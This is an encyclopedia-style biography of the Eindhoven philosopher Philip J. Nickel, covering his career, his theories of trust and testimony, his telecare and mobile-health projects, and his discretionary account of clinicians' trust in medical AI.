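# Philip J. Nickel, philosopher of trust and technology at Eindhoven

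## Education, academic posts and research questions

Philip J. Nickel is a philosopher of trust and technology and an associate professor in the Philosophy and Ethics group at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Nickel received a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles in 2002, taught at the University of California, Irvine, and moved to Eindhoven at the end of 2008. Most of Nickel's publications are in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, or in applied ethics, especially the ethics of medicine and technology.

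Most of this work concerns the question of when people have reason to trust the technology they rely on in nearly everything they do. On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Nickel adds that the question matters especially when we are "vulnerable and limited in our knowledge and capacities". An older profile, *Philip Nickel*, on the site of 4TU.Ethics, a joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, includes the question but not this addition. The addition fits his work from the period between the two profiles, much of which concerns patients.

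According to the PhilPeople abstract of Nickel's chapter "Trust in technological systems" (2013), no single person, not even a trained scientist or engineer, can know enough about food production, housing, medicine and transport to make a calculated choice about relying on most of the technology involved. People rely on it anyway, which raises the question of whether they have good grounds for doing so and what those grounds could be.

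### Reliance, trust, expectation and testimony

In a 2009 interview with *Cursor*, the newspaper of Eindhoven University of Technology, Nickel used the example of a coffee machine, which can illustrate all the basic terms. Someone who presses the button and drinks the coffee relies on the machine, because they act on the assumption that it will supply something drinkable and safe. Most people who do this also have a predictive expectation, a belief that the coffee will be fine, usually because it was fine yesterday. Neither reliance nor a predictive expectation implies that anyone has an obligation.

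The drinker may think that the technician who cleans the machine ought to keep it free of mould, and may blame the technician for skipping the job. This is a normative expectation. People can have this kind of expectation without a matching prediction, and vice versa. People in the office may know that the technician misses every other visit and still think the technician ought to come. They may also be nearly certain that a colleague will have a second cup at eleven, without thinking the colleague has a duty to drink it. Trust, as Nickel uses the word, is reliance that includes a normative expectation. The person who trusts counts on someone and also holds them to a standard.

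In philosophy, testimony means any assertion, in or out of court, that a hearer takes as a reason to believe what the speaker asserts. If a colleague says the technician came this morning, anyone who believes it because the colleague said so is relying on testimony.

In the interview, Nickel described trust as "placing a bet on people or organizations" while also expecting them to act responsibly. A bet can be sensible even at poor odds. For example, a thirsty person may put a coin into a drinks machine that usually jams, because the canteen has closed and the coin is a small loss. They judge it worthwhile to rely on the machine without predicting that it will work. In "Trust, staking, and expectations", also from 2009, Nickel separates these two judgments and prefers the account of trust based on betting, or "staking", to the one based on prediction.

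Nickel told *Cursor* that nobody in philosophy or social science had yet proposed this definition. It was new in combining two existing ideas. Social scientists already had accounts of trust as a bet, according to the abstract of the 2009 article. Nickel had defended the moral part in "Trust and Obligation-Ascription" (2007), where he argued that trusting someone to do something implies ascribing to them an obligation to do it.

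After the smaller example of the coffee machine, Nickel asked the interviewer to imagine a machine worth a million euros, on which its builders, its users and the public all depend, and said that the interesting decisions about trust arise in such cases. On this view, people have to trust others whenever they lack full control and full information. They must then decide what information to base their trust on, a practical question Nickel also raised in 2009. Nobody has time to study an entire track record, and rough stereotypes are not good enough. Nickel's example of the consequences of getting this wrong was the scandal over Chinese milk containing the industrial chemical melamine, which showed how hard it is to rebuild trust after a breach.

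The technician in the example can have obligations, but it is much less obvious that a machine can, and so less obvious that anyone can trust a machine in Nickel's sense. "Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?", a joint paper from 2010, addresses this problem, which comes up again in the later work on medical AI.

### Los Angeles, Irvine and Eindhoven

UCLA's department register, *Ph.D.’s (2000–present)*, lists Barbara Herman, a specialist in Kant's ethics, as Nickel's dissertation advisor. In *Moral Dependence*, Nickel (2002) asked whether people may rely on one another's word about right and wrong as they do about other matters. He had published an article on moral testimony in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* the year before.

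From 2003 to 2008 Nickel was an assistant professor at Irvine, in a post spanning the Department of Philosophy and the School of Biological Sciences, according to his Eindhoven University of Technology staff profile, *Philip Nickel*. His 2007 publications reflect both sides of the post: the article on trust and obligation, and a chapter on human embryonic stem cells in a University of California Press volume on the stem cell debate. In the chapter, he considers whether individuals should ever conduct such research and whether the law should permit it, and touches on whether the government should pay for it. He was therefore working on both biomedical ethics and the theory of trust before he moved to Eindhoven, though as separate subjects.

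Nickel joined TU/e in December 2008 as an assistant professor in the School of Industrial Engineering and Innovation Sciences (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2009). UCLA also lists a position as senior researcher at the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, the forerunner of 4TU.Ethics, and tenure at Eindhoven, where Nickel is now an associate professor.

According to the interview, Nickel at first taught master's students in the School, gave introductory classes for other departments such as Chemical Engineering, and helped Felicitas Kraemer and Andreas Spahn run a seminar on ethics and technology for doctoral students at the Dutch research school for ethics. The bachelor's course, "Ethics and Technology", used cases, some from chemical engineering, about safety, sustainability, what to tell the public and how to treat colleagues. It aimed to show students that design decisions have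 ethical consequences and that engineers influence them, so that ethics would become part of designing. Nickel seems to have liked the company of Dutch engineers, and praised their "willingness to get started". According to the university, Nickel's more recent teaching covers risk and safety as well as the ethics of technology.

Some of Nickel's writing from Eindhoven has little to do with machines. In "Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis" (2010), he argues that a person whose evidence for a claim is adequate but not conclusive can choose to believe it or to suspend judgment, and that the choice can express stable character traits. This is a moderate form of doxastic voluntarism, the view that belief is sometimes under the control of the will. It differs from the pragmatist idea that people may believe something because believing it is useful, since here the evidence itself leaves both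 options open. A 2016 Dutch-language article, "Vrijheid door scepticisme" ("Freedom through scepticism"), extends this idea by arguing that a scepticism that permits suspending judgment, without demanding it, gives people more options about what to believe and in that respect more freedom.

### The telecare and behaviour-change projects

In 2013 and 2014 Nickel led "Medical Trust Beyond Clinical Walls", a project on telecare, the care of patients at home through devices and online systems. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it, and two companies, Mobihealth and Sananet Care, paid a share. The 4TU.Ethics project page lists three aims: to find out how people with chronic diseases come to trust telecare, to determine when that trust is well-grounded, and to draw up guidelines for introducing such services responsibly.

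A patient in this setting might measure blood pressure at home, enter the reading in an app, and receive advice from an "e-coach" program to take a medicine or do some exercises. This advice used to come from a doctor who knew the patient. According to Medical Xpress' *Confidence in your e-coach* (2014), the group studied the psychological factors that determine whether patients trust an e-coach, the philosophical principles that would justify their trust, and the design of the interface. Patient associations, health insurers and professional associations of doctors and physiotherapists also took part.

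The group ended with five recommendations:

- Doctors should share care with the software and not hand it over entirely. They should put their expertise into its development, and they could be present when a patient first uses it or advise on the forms about personal data.
- An independent expert body should check and certify medical apps, and could look for hidden commercial objectives.
- Users should have a forum for good and bad experiences, like those that exist for restaurants.
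- Developers should state which values an app serves, and whether it has a profit motive.
- Patients should be able to adapt the system within responsible limits, so that the e-coach respects a decision to skip the daily walk on a hot day.

Medical Xpress presents all five measures as ways to increase patients' confidence, which is a slightly different goal from finding out when that confidence is well-grounded. Certification serves both goals, because an inspector who looks for hidden motives gives patients evidence about the app. The recommendation is somewhat pointed, since two makers of medical apps had helped to pay for the research. Adaptable settings, such as an option that lets patients skip walks, may make an app more pleasant to use without making it more reliable. They protect patients' freedom to live as they want, and autonomy was one of the project's concerns. The article gives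 no figures on how much any of the measures changes patients' trust.

A longer project, "Mobile Support Systems for Behavior Change", followed and ran from 21 June 2017 to 31 August 2023, according to its record at Eindhoven University of Technology. NWO's programme for responsible innovation also funded this project, which brought together the Philosophy and Ethics group, TU/e's Human Technology Interaction group and Philips Research, according to the university's profile of Lily Frank, a colleague who worked on it. The subject was now any mobile system meant to get people to live more healthily, whether or not they are ill.

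According to Frank's page *Projects and grants*, such systems might prevent chronic illness and save money, but few people adopt them. The researchers identified trust, consent and intrinsic motivation as issues to study. They called the technology "nebulous" because it consists of a cloud of data as well as physical devices, its effects are often unpredictable, and users cannot see how it arrives at its decisions. This makes it difficult to trust and also difficult to consent to, since consent ordinarily requires knowing roughly what one is agreeing to. The researchers also worried that outside rewards might displace a person's own wish to be healthy, so that someone who walks to earn points, for example, may stop walking when the points are no longer offered.

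This last problem was the theme of the project's workshop in February 2020. The announcement, Eindhoven University of Technology's *Considering Health Behavior Change*, observed that most changes in behaviour last only briefly. The first day covered trust and consent, and included a talk by the doctoral candidate Iris Loosman on rethinking consent in mobile health. The second was for designers and psychologists. Loosman's doctoral research, on trust and consent in behaviour-change systems, was the part of the project closest to Nickel's own themes. Loosman defended the thesis on 7 June 2024, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Iris Loosman*. Nickel also organised a conference in April 2023 on the "datafication" of health, which the university lists among the project's activities.

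### Advisory work and co-authors

Nickel has advised on ethics outside the university at least three times, according to entries from Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e). From 2016 to 2018, Nickel provided ethics oversight for the DECISION project, a consultancy for the biotechnology company Ncardia in Belgium (*Ethics oversight for DECISION project*). On 10 July 2019, Nickel advised a committee of the Dutch Centre for Ethics and Health on the ethics of medical devices; the entry lists the Dutch health ministry as the client (*Centrum voor Ethiek en Gezondheid*). In October 2023, Nickel attended a meeting in Edinburgh as a member of the AICE project's external ethics advisory board (*AICE Consortium Meeting (Event)*). The entries do not include the advice itself. Nickel's public profiles at TU/e, 4TU.Ethics and PhilPeople list no editorial posts.

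Nickel has also given talks on these themes, including "Being Pragmatic about Trust" at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government in September 2014 (Eindhoven University of Technology, *Invited Talk, Being Pragmatic about Trust, Blavatnik School of Government*). Nickel published a chapter with the same title in 2017. In May 2018 Nickel gave a keynote on e-coaches to a professional audience (Eindhoven University of Technology, *Invited Talk, The health e-coach and the ethics of trust*). A September 2024 talk in Leuven, on the virtues people need under deep uncertainty, was part of Nickel's work in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year Dutch research programme.

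Nickel is the sole author of many of the main papers on trust, but has had regular co-authors in other work. "On Testimony and Transmission" (2014, listed in Philosophie.ch's *Philip J. Nickel*), written with the epistemologist J. Adam Carter, discusses whether a speaker must know something in order to pass on knowledge of it. Nickel wrote a 2023 paper on justice and empowerment in digital health with Frank, Loosman and A. Vinnikova as part of the behaviour-change project. A 2022 paper with the philosophers of technology Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel, included in the department's list on PhilPeople, examines the role of moral uncertainty when technology changes morality. Rankless' *Philip J. Nickel*, a page of publication statistics, also lists Peter Kroes as a co-author. The largest collaboration was a 2023 review in the journal *Patterns*, with sixteen authors, on the history of explainable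 AI in biomedicine, meaning AI whose outputs people can understand and check.

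## Moral testimony and the nature of trust, 2001 to 2017

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Few philosophers object to people learning most of what they know from others, but in "Moral testimony and its authority" (2001), Nickel argued that morality is partly an exception. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he starts from the claim that an action is morally good only if the person doing it recognises the moral reasons for it. Morality therefore requires people to understand moral claims and to act from that understanding. Someone who has only taken another person's word may lack this understanding, and so may fall short of what morality requires even when the advice was correct.

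Suppose a respected colleague tells a nurse that it would be wrong to tell a patient's brother about the diagnosis. The nurse rightly keeps quiet, but if the nurse has no idea why telling him would be wrong, the only reason for keeping quiet is that the colleague said so. Nickel calls the account "cognitivist", meaning that it treats moral claims as beliefs that can be true or false. So the colleague may have moral knowledge to pass on, and the nurse may have a true belief and good evidence for it. The complaint is that the nurse may still not see what makes the belief true.

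Nickel's 2002 dissertation leaves more room for moral testimony than this may suggest. He defines moral dependence as believing a moral claim on someone's word, where that word remains one's reason for believing it. On this definition, the nurse is no longer dependent after working out that patients should decide who knows about their illness, even if the colleague's remark prompted the thought.

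Nickel then asks whether people have any reason to think another person's moral claims are true. He answers that they do if they can identify people who are good at moral deliberation. Trust and cooperation provide another justification, but Nickel considers it unreliable because people can trust and cooperate with those who are morally bad. He also argues that dependence on others helps explain why people hold the moral beliefs they do. Children get particular beliefs this way and can also pick up new ways of justifying beliefs. Nickel also considers whether a dependent person can be a good moral agent. He argues that autonomy limits dependence, but that another person's word can make someone more aware of what is morally important.

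Later writers often cite the article for a blunter claim than Nickel makes. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, lists it first among works by philosophers who think it bad to form a moral belief by simply trusting what someone says. On their view, it is fine to take someone's word that it is raining, but not that eating meat is wrong. Nickel belongs on the list, but he writes in the abstract only that people "sometimes" fail to meet the requirement, and he allows in his dissertation that moral beliefs formed this way can have a justification.

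Jones and Schroeter (2014), replying to another critic, hold that a person can be properly oriented towards moral reasons at second hand, through testimony. The first step of Nickel's argument seems to need the opposite assumption. When people make decisions together, each sometimes has to defer to the other's judgment, and Jones and Schroeter argue that refusing to allow this can distort or even derail joint deliberation. Two sisters might, for example, be choosing care for their father, when only one has lived with him for the past year. She says that a certain home would humiliate him, and the other accepts this without quite seeing why. The second sister seems to be acting well, perhaps better than if she had held out for a full explanation. Nickel could answer that she understands the general reason, that one should not humiliate one's father, and relies on her sister only for how it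 applies. That answer works for this case, but it is harder to say where general understanding ends and application begins.

### The Obligation-Ascription Thesis

Nickel's dissertation treats trust as a doubtful source of moral belief, and *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* (2007) takes trust itself as its subject. Nickel argues there that if E trusts F to do X, E ascribes to F an obligation to do X. E ascribes an obligation by regarding the action as required of F and blame as appropriate if F fails. The converse does not hold, since a landlord can think a tenant obliged to pay the rent without trusting the tenant to pay it.

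Nickel separates the attitude of trust from its grounds in reply to what seems to be a counterexample, that criminals trust one another and may not care about morality at all. For example, one smuggler may rely on a second to deliver a shipment because the second will need a boat next month and cannot risk making enemies. This ground is entirely self-interested, but the first smuggler's attitude can still be that the second must deliver and will be to blame otherwise. So the thesis, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, is compatible with "amoral trust", meaning trust among amoral persons. Although one may doubt that a truly amoral person can think anyone obliged to do anything, treating a delivery as required and being ready to blame seems to take less than a concern for morality.

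The thesis also put Nickel at odds with Paul Faulkner and others who define trust more narrowly. They hold that the person who trusts expects the other to be moved by the fact that someone is relying on them. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, calls this "dependence-responsiveness" and gives cases of trust without it. In one, Professor Zorn writes long comments on essays although everyone knows that almost no students read them. Sam, a student, thinks all professors should write such comments, expects Zorn to continue, and would resent getting an essay back without any. Sam cannot sensibly think that Zorn writes them because Sam is relying on her. In another case, a hotel owner posts a final price of €68 on a forum that users generally distrust. The post is accurate, though the owner expects few people to believe it. A traveller does believe it and would resent being charged a different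 price. In both cases, the obligation that the truster ascribes to the other person is enough to make sense of the resentment.

Much of the interest in dependence-responsiveness came from the theory of testimony. If a speaker takes extra care because a listener is relying on them, the listener has a reason to believe them that an eavesdropper lacks. A defender might try to accommodate Zorn by requiring only that the trusted person think somebody is relying on them. Nickel points out that this would put the eavesdropper in the same position as the listener, removing the difference the theory was supposed to explain. He thinks that where such differences are real, something other than trust explains them better.

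### Trust as a prediction and trust as a bet

The 2007 thesis concerns how people regard those they trust, but it leaves open what makes them willing to rely on someone in the first place. In "Trust, staking, and expectations" (2009), Nickel weighs two answers: they judge that the person is likely to perform (the predictive account), or they judge that relying on the person is worthwhile (the staking account).

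An invented example shows how much these can differ. A traveller has left a coat worth €110 on a train. A stranger who found it offers to post it for €10 in advance, and the traveller thinks there is a 30% chance that it will arrive. The traveller also needs to get their own violin, worth €5,000, to another city. A careful friend offers to carry it uninsured, which would save €100 in shipping. The traveller thinks there is a 95% chance that it will arrive intact, and assumes that otherwise it will be a total loss.

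| | Chance of success | Result if it works | Result if it fails | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger posts the coat | 30% | +€100 | −€10 | +€23 |
| Friend carries the violin | 95% | +€100 | −€4,900 | −€150 |

For the coat, the average is 0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × 10 = 23. For the violin, it is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 4,900 = −150. If G is the gain from success and L the loss from failure, relying on someone beats not relying on them whenever the chance of success is above L/(G + L). That threshold is about 9% for the coat and 98% for the violin. So on the predictive account the traveller trusts the friend and not the stranger, and on the staking account it is the other way round. (The calculation leaves out any dislike of risk, which would make the violin look even worse.)

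In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) credit the staking account, which Nickel prefers, with explaining why trust becomes harder to justify as the stakes rise. Their example is Q, who runs a protest group under a repressive government and is deciding whether to invite Ron. If Ron betrays the group, Q may go to prison, so Q needs much better grounds for trusting him than someone recruiting for a choir would. The high stakes also mean that Ron needs courage to be reliable at all, and that trustworthy people in such a country have reason to hide signs of their trustworthiness.

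But a bet by itself does not seem to be trust. Nickel and Vaesen also describe a client who hires a dredging company, investigates its whole history and monitors every stage of the job. They observe that this client has less need to trust the company. If trust were only a willingness to bet, it is hard to see why checks that make the bet safer would reduce the need for trust. A lost bet also gives no one a reason for resentment, just as nobody can reasonably be angry with a coin for landing tails.

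The definition of trust that Nickel gave Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper in 2009 adds a moral expectation. In the example, the traveller trusts the stranger if the traveller thinks that the €10 is worth risking and that the stranger, having taken it, ought to post the coat. If the traveller risks the money without that expectation, it is only a bet.

### Trust in artefacts

Moral expectations fit people better than machines, a problem Nickel first took up in *Can we make sense of the notion of trustworthy technology?* (2010). Nickel, Franssen and Kroes ask there whether artefacts can be trustworthy in a proper sense, and find a difficulty with each of the main kinds of account. If trust is a purely rational choice about whom or what to rely on, a machine can be trustworthy, but calling it trustworthy is in principle no different from calling it reliable. Engineers already have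 that concept, which they define as the probability that an item will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Other accounts define trustworthiness by the trusted party's motives, which distinguishes it from reliability, but machines lack those motives. They conclude that even the most favourable candidates, intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems made up of people and machines, do not straightforwardly fit. Any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ a good deal from trustworthiness between people.

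Nickel soon proposed such a notion in a chapter that appeared in 2013. In the draft of that chapter, *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) argues that a driver who trusts a car trusts the car itself, and he rejects the obvious alternative that the driver really trusts the manufacturer. People can trust something to perform in a certain way only if they could rely on that very thing to do it. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, not on Honda's employees, who do not fire it. Nickel does not deny that the driver may also trust Honda, or blame it later, but that is a separate attitude with a separate object.

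On this "Entitlement Account", trusting something means being willing to rely on it and being committed to the view that relying on it is worthwhile and that one is entitled to its performance. This entitlement is more than a well-founded prediction but less than a right that somebody has a duty to honour. People express it when they say that the computer was *supposed* to save the document. Nickel's main evidence is the anger and frustration people feel at a car that will not start. A mere judgment of probability would give them reason to be puzzled at most, since a likely event can still fail to happen. In an example credited to Peter Kroes, a gambler has no reason to be angry with a coin that lands the wrong way, but someone whose good coin jams a vending machine does have reason to be annoyed.

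Nickel aims only to show that people have this attitude and that it is intelligible, whether or not it is legitimate. That is his answer to the objection that shouting at a car is silly. The answer is fair, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it first sounds. C. Thi Nguyen later defended direct trust in objects on a different basis. He argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that a climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. He also thinks that people can be betrayed by objects such as smartphones, because trusting an object makes it part of their own agency.

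Nickel also warns against inferring trust from reliance that people cannot avoid. A paper on electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates had treated the absence of recount requests as perhaps the clearest sign that voters trusted the system. The electorate was a few thousand citizens chosen by the rulers' courts, and the paper did not cover anyone else's views. Nickel suggests asking instead whether people would choose the system if they had a real alternative, and whether they would feel entitled to its safety and fairness.

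Designers should therefore give people sound reasons for trust, not merely build something reliable and then persuade people to use it. Nickel considers the objection that most people handle probabilities badly, and replies that good evidence need not involve probabilities. People can understand that a regulator will punish a failure, or that an independent body has staked its reputation on a product. The telecare group's call for certified medical apps, a few years later, follows the same reasoning. Nickel uses Plato's reply to a similar puzzle about knowledge to explain what reasons add when a product is already reliable. Without reasons, a true belief is easily lost. Someone who trusts a social network because friends have had no trouble may abandon it after one friend wrongly blames the software for a leak, whereas someone who knows that inspectors have checked it may hesitate to leave.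 Giving people reasons also treats them with respect.

### Engineers who "stand behind" their work

People sometimes extend their trust beyond a technology to its engineers. In *Trust in engineering*, a 2021 chapter, Nickel describes users as relying directly on a bridge or heart monitor while engineers they have never met "stand behind" it. Trust in the engineers is indirect, running in a line from user to technology to engineer, and becomes visible when something fails. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, killing dozens of workers, people blamed the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and lost confidence in engineers generally. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people seem to have distrusted mainly companies and government regulators. Nickel attributes the change partly to the state taking responsibility for technological risk and partly to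 the spread of auditing and internal control.

The chapter is more cautious than the earlier one about ordinary artefacts. A driver crossing a bridge may just be relying on it strategically, and Nickel says the concept of trust arguably explains nothing extra there, though a footnote refers readers to the 2013 chapter for the other side. Nickel sees automated systems as different. The strongest reason is that people can assess such a system's output as correct or incorrect, or its answer as relevant, much as they assess what a person says. Engineers also stand behind these systems, as they do behind buses and bannisters, and designers give them faces and polite manners, which invite trust without justifying it. Nickel concludes that these factors together make it plausible to speak of trust in complex automation.

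He then proposes, as hypotheses for discussion, two conditions for that trust to be warranted. The user would have to accept the system's reasons as relevant after learning what they were, and would need some positive support for thinking it competent, such as experience or the judgment of peers. His example is recruitment software that ignores applicants' sex, age and name for the sake of fairness. A recruiter who believes that fairness requires affirmative action could find the software working against that value, even if it performed well by its own standard.

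### Trust as an explanation of cooperation

In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Nickel (2017) argues that if trust is as important for understanding society as it seems, a theory of trust should show how it arises from people's needs and interests, and how it helps to explain cooperation and the institutions that support cooperation. He calls this the Explanatory Constraint.

Economists study trust with the Trust Game. In Nickel's version, Francesca can give George $20, which George will turn into $80, and George alone decides whether to give anything back. Francesca hands over the money because she guesses that George regards her as an enemy and likes to keep enemies close. Social scientists would call this trust, but most philosophers would not, because they think trust requires particular motives, such as optimism about the other's goodwill or a moral expectation. Nickel includes his own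 2009 account among these restrictive views.

Nickel's main argument against stricter theories of trust uses the historian Francis Parkman's account of the French explorer La Salle, who landed with armed men in an Illinois settlement. Both sides displayed a calumet, or ceremonial pipe, and the Illinois were soon feeding the visitors by hand. The two groups shared almost no customs and had little reason to believe in each other's goodwill. If defenders of the stricter theories deny that this was trust, they cannot use trust to explain any cooperation that grew out of the meeting, although the process looks the same whatever the motives were. If they say it was trust, they must credit both sides with attitudes that Parkman does not describe and that neither side had good grounds for.

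Nickel thinks it can be worthwhile to define trust more narrowly than as any willingness to rely on others, if the restriction marks a real psychological difference, such as the one some researchers draw between trust and confidence based on a track record. Even dependence-responsiveness meets this standard well if it includes people who respond out of concern for their reputation or fear of sanctions, though Nickel still denies that all trust involves it. He also does not think the argument is decisive. Trust is a politically contested concept, and no group of scientists has the authority to define it as doctors may define arthritis. Philosophers' intuitions are not a much more reliable guide, since some languages hardly distinguish trust from reliance. In Dutch, for instance, *vertrouwen* can be used for both.

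The 2007 thesis fits this case better than one might expect, mostly because it separates the attitude of trust from the grounds for it. La Salle and the Illinois could have had purely strategic grounds for relying on each other and still have thought that someone who had shown the calumet must not attack. Nickel says that either side could appropriately have felt betrayed "in a certain sense" by an attack or by poisoned food, but he leaves open whether that feeling implies moral blame. If it does not, the case does not fully fit the thesis, which explains obligation partly through blame. In 2017 Nickel describes his theory in terms of normative expectation, a looser idea that covers the case more easily. He adds that holding people to norms is a basic way of getting them to cooperate, and that when it fails people often turn to sanctions and institutions, so the theory helps explain how both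 arise.

Francesca's case is harder for Nickel's theory to accommodate. On either version, she does not trust George unless she also thinks he ought to return some of the money. Yet her $20 could begin the same lasting cooperation as anyone else's, and Nickel criticizes restrictive theories for excluding just such cases.

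## Trust in digital health care and medical AI, 2011 to the present

Nickel has applied this theory of trust mostly to health care, where patients often depend on technology they cannot check themselves. "Ethics in e-trust and e-trustworthiness" (2011) deals with computer systems that give patients medical information, advice, a diagnosis or even treatment with no clinician in between. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, those who design, make or deploy such a system are ethically obliged to give users evidence that it is trustworthy. Nickel asks the same of designers in general in the 2013 chapter. Suppose a program that checks photographs of moles is as accurate as a dermatologist, but its maker publishes no test results. A patient who uses it will probably come to no harm, but cannot tell it from a worse program that looks the same.

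In "Sound Trust and the Ethics of Telecare" (2017), Nickel and Voerman find that the traditional approach of starting from a set of principles in medical ethics gives limited insight into what, if anything, is wrong with web-based telecare. They trace the main concerns to a shift in trust as the physician becomes less central and new people, companies and programs become involved. Trust in these newcomers is sound if the patient has good reasons for it. Nickel later cited the paper for the point that trust is unsound when a system has a second use that the user does not know about and would not endorse, which can be true even of an accurate system.

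In a 2019 chapter on medical data, Nickel adds that people often do not know what data organisations collect about them, how they analyse it or who has it. He argues that this undermines their trust in those organisations and their ability to know their own moral obligations regarding the data.

"Justice and empowerment through digital health" (2023) criticises the promise that digital tools will put people in charge of their health. Nickel and his co-authors warn that this promise can suggest that people have more control over their health, and more responsibility for it, than is realistic or fair. De Proost and Grey objected that the paper should have embraced relational autonomy (the idea that autonomy depends on social relationships) and the capability approach (which asks what people are really able to do and be). A 2024 reply distinguished between welcoming these ideas and using them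 to define empowerment.

### The case against trusting medical AI

"Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence: A Discretionary Account" (2022) turns from patients to the clinicians who use AI to support their decisions. Several philosophers had argued that clinicians can rely on these programs but cannot trust them. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, contrasts a thief who merely relies on a homeowner to go out at nine every Monday with a patient who both relies on and trusts his doctor of 15 years. Philosophers usually explain the difference by the trusted person's motives or obligations, and an AI system has neither. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital. Hatherley cites Nickel and Vaesen's chapter on risk for the point about obligations, so Nickel was answering an argument that drew partly on his own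 work.

Hatherley is mainly worried about patients. He argues that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. Patients will then depend on something that cannot have the motives or obligations of a good doctor. Mark Ryan, another critic, is more concerned about responsibility. He argues that calling AI trustworthy gives it a status it does not have and takes responsibility away from the people who develop and deploy it.

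Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò had already defended trust in medical AI using a much less demanding account of trust. On their account of "simple trust", a physician trusts a system by relying on it without trying to learn more about how well it works. After a few hundred scans, for example, a radiologist may have a settled view of a program's usual errors and stop checking.

Nickel thinks the simple trust account is too thin. It makes trust largely a matter of how physicians manage their own checking, and it leaves only them to blame if they stop too early, even though the company may have told them that the program was reliable enough for the job. Hatherley (2023) rejects simple trust for a different reason in the doctoral thesis *Data over dialogue*. On this account, a thief who stops watching a house because he is sure of the owner's routine would count as trusting her,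 although he only predicts what she will do.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that trust includes reliance. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust in general as reliance plus some "extra factor". Participants in the debate disagree about what that factor is and whether people can sensibly trust a program.

### Discretionary authority

Nickel's extra factor is discretion. A clinician trusts an AI application if they are disposed to give it discretionary authority over questions of practical importance because of their normative and predictive expectations about its performance in that setting.

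He takes the idea of discretion from legal philosophy. According to H. L. A. Hart, someone has discretion when no principle laid down in advance settles the answer, even if it is clear which factors they must weigh. A doctor deciding whether to give a frail patient a certain treatment often has this kind of discretion, because the guidelines and test results do not settle the matter and the doctor decides by experience. If the hospital introduces a colour-coded risk score, calculated from the patient's chart and blood tests, and the doctor comes to decide largely by the colour, the doctor has handed over some of that discretion. This can happen even if the doctor can still overrule the score, because the score influences which decisions seem reasonable to colleagues.

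Trust requires both parts of the definition. A doctor alone on a night shift may follow a program's advice only because nobody else is there to ask. The doctor then gives the program authority without trusting it, because the doctor doesn't think that it can and should do the job. A doctor who thinks well of a program but has no use for it doesn't trust it either.

Nickel argues that people can have normative expectations of a program because it has a function, and a function sets a standard for what a thing ought to do. A program for predicting which patients will return to hospital ought to predict this reasonably well, however likely a particular doctor thinks it is to succeed. Many medical programs also present something as true, such as that a patient has a 30% risk. People who assert things commit themselves to having grounds for them, and Nickel thinks it plausible that similar norms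 explain what users expect of artificial statements. He does not claim that people confuse artificial statements with human assertions, and cites research showing that they judge an algorithm's statements by different rules of thumb.

Here Nickel moves away from his Obligation-Ascription Thesis of 2007. He now says that the normative part of trust can differ between kinds of trust. An AI application is "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". AI practitioners bear the obligation and must ensure that the application does its job without undermining values such as fairness, patients' well-being and transparency.

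Nickel quotes advice to AI practitioners that people will trust an AI more readily at first if it looks like a humanoid or a loyal pet. Ryan would see this as a reason to stop talking about trust. Nickel draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that practitioners who invite doctors' trust and encourage them to hand over their judgment take on a commitment to those doctors, and that talk of mere reliance makes this commitment harder to see. But a friendly appearance is no evidence that a program can predict anything, so by the standard of his 2011 paper, a company that offers doctors little else has not met its obligation.

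Nickel says that practitioners owe this obligation to the clinician, because the clinician gave up the discretion. He also mentions a duty of care to patients, who suffer if the program is wrong, and the general duties that come with any new medical technology still apply. His account is meant to add that a doctor who relied on a misleading score has their own complaint against the people who supplied it, in addition to the patient's.

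### Trusting people through a program

If the obligation belongs to practitioners, perhaps clinicians are really trusting those practitioners. Nickel sketches a version of this reductive view, beginning with the difficulty that most doctors never meet the people who built their software and could not name them. He compares this to someone quarantined at home who receives many parcels and comes to trust whoever delivers them, without knowing whether it is one person or several. This seems to be real trust in people, even though the recipient doesn't know them.

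A second difficulty is that doctors rely on the program's output. A doctor who accepts a risk score is not taking an engineer's word for it. Judging that the program works well is also different from judging its engineers, because good engineers can produce a bad program and bad engineers can produce a good one by luck.

Nickel's solution is that the doctor's attitude has two objects. The direct object is the program, which the doctor gives discretion and expects to perform well. The indirect object is the practitioners, who are obliged to ensure that the program meets this expectation. The doctor trusts them through the program, somewhat as a concertgoer may form a view of a composer through the music without knowing the composer's name. Nickel admits that the analogy is imperfect. One difference is that a listener can judge a piece by hearing it, whereas a doctor may need hundreds of patients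 to find out whether a risk score is any good.

### Four questions about a readmission score

Nickel proposes four questions for deciding whether trust in a particular application is well placed, and illustrates them with programs that predict which patients will return to hospital. A hypothetical hospital, for example, sends 200 patients home each month and has enough nurses to visit 20 of them. A program uses each patient's record to estimate the percentage chance of readmission within 30 days, then colours the 20 highest scores red and the others amber or green.

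Clinicians can give a program authority over different questions. The percentage estimates how likely a patient is to return, while in one of Nickel's examples a program identifies which intervention would do most to prevent readmission. The patients most likely to return aren't always the ones an intervention would help most. A patient with advanced heart failure may have a 60% chance of returning whatever anyone does, while another, at 25%, may only need someone to explain the pills. If the doctor sends nurses to every patient the program marks as high-risk, the doctor is in effect using it to decide who would benefit most from a visit, which nobody designed it to do.

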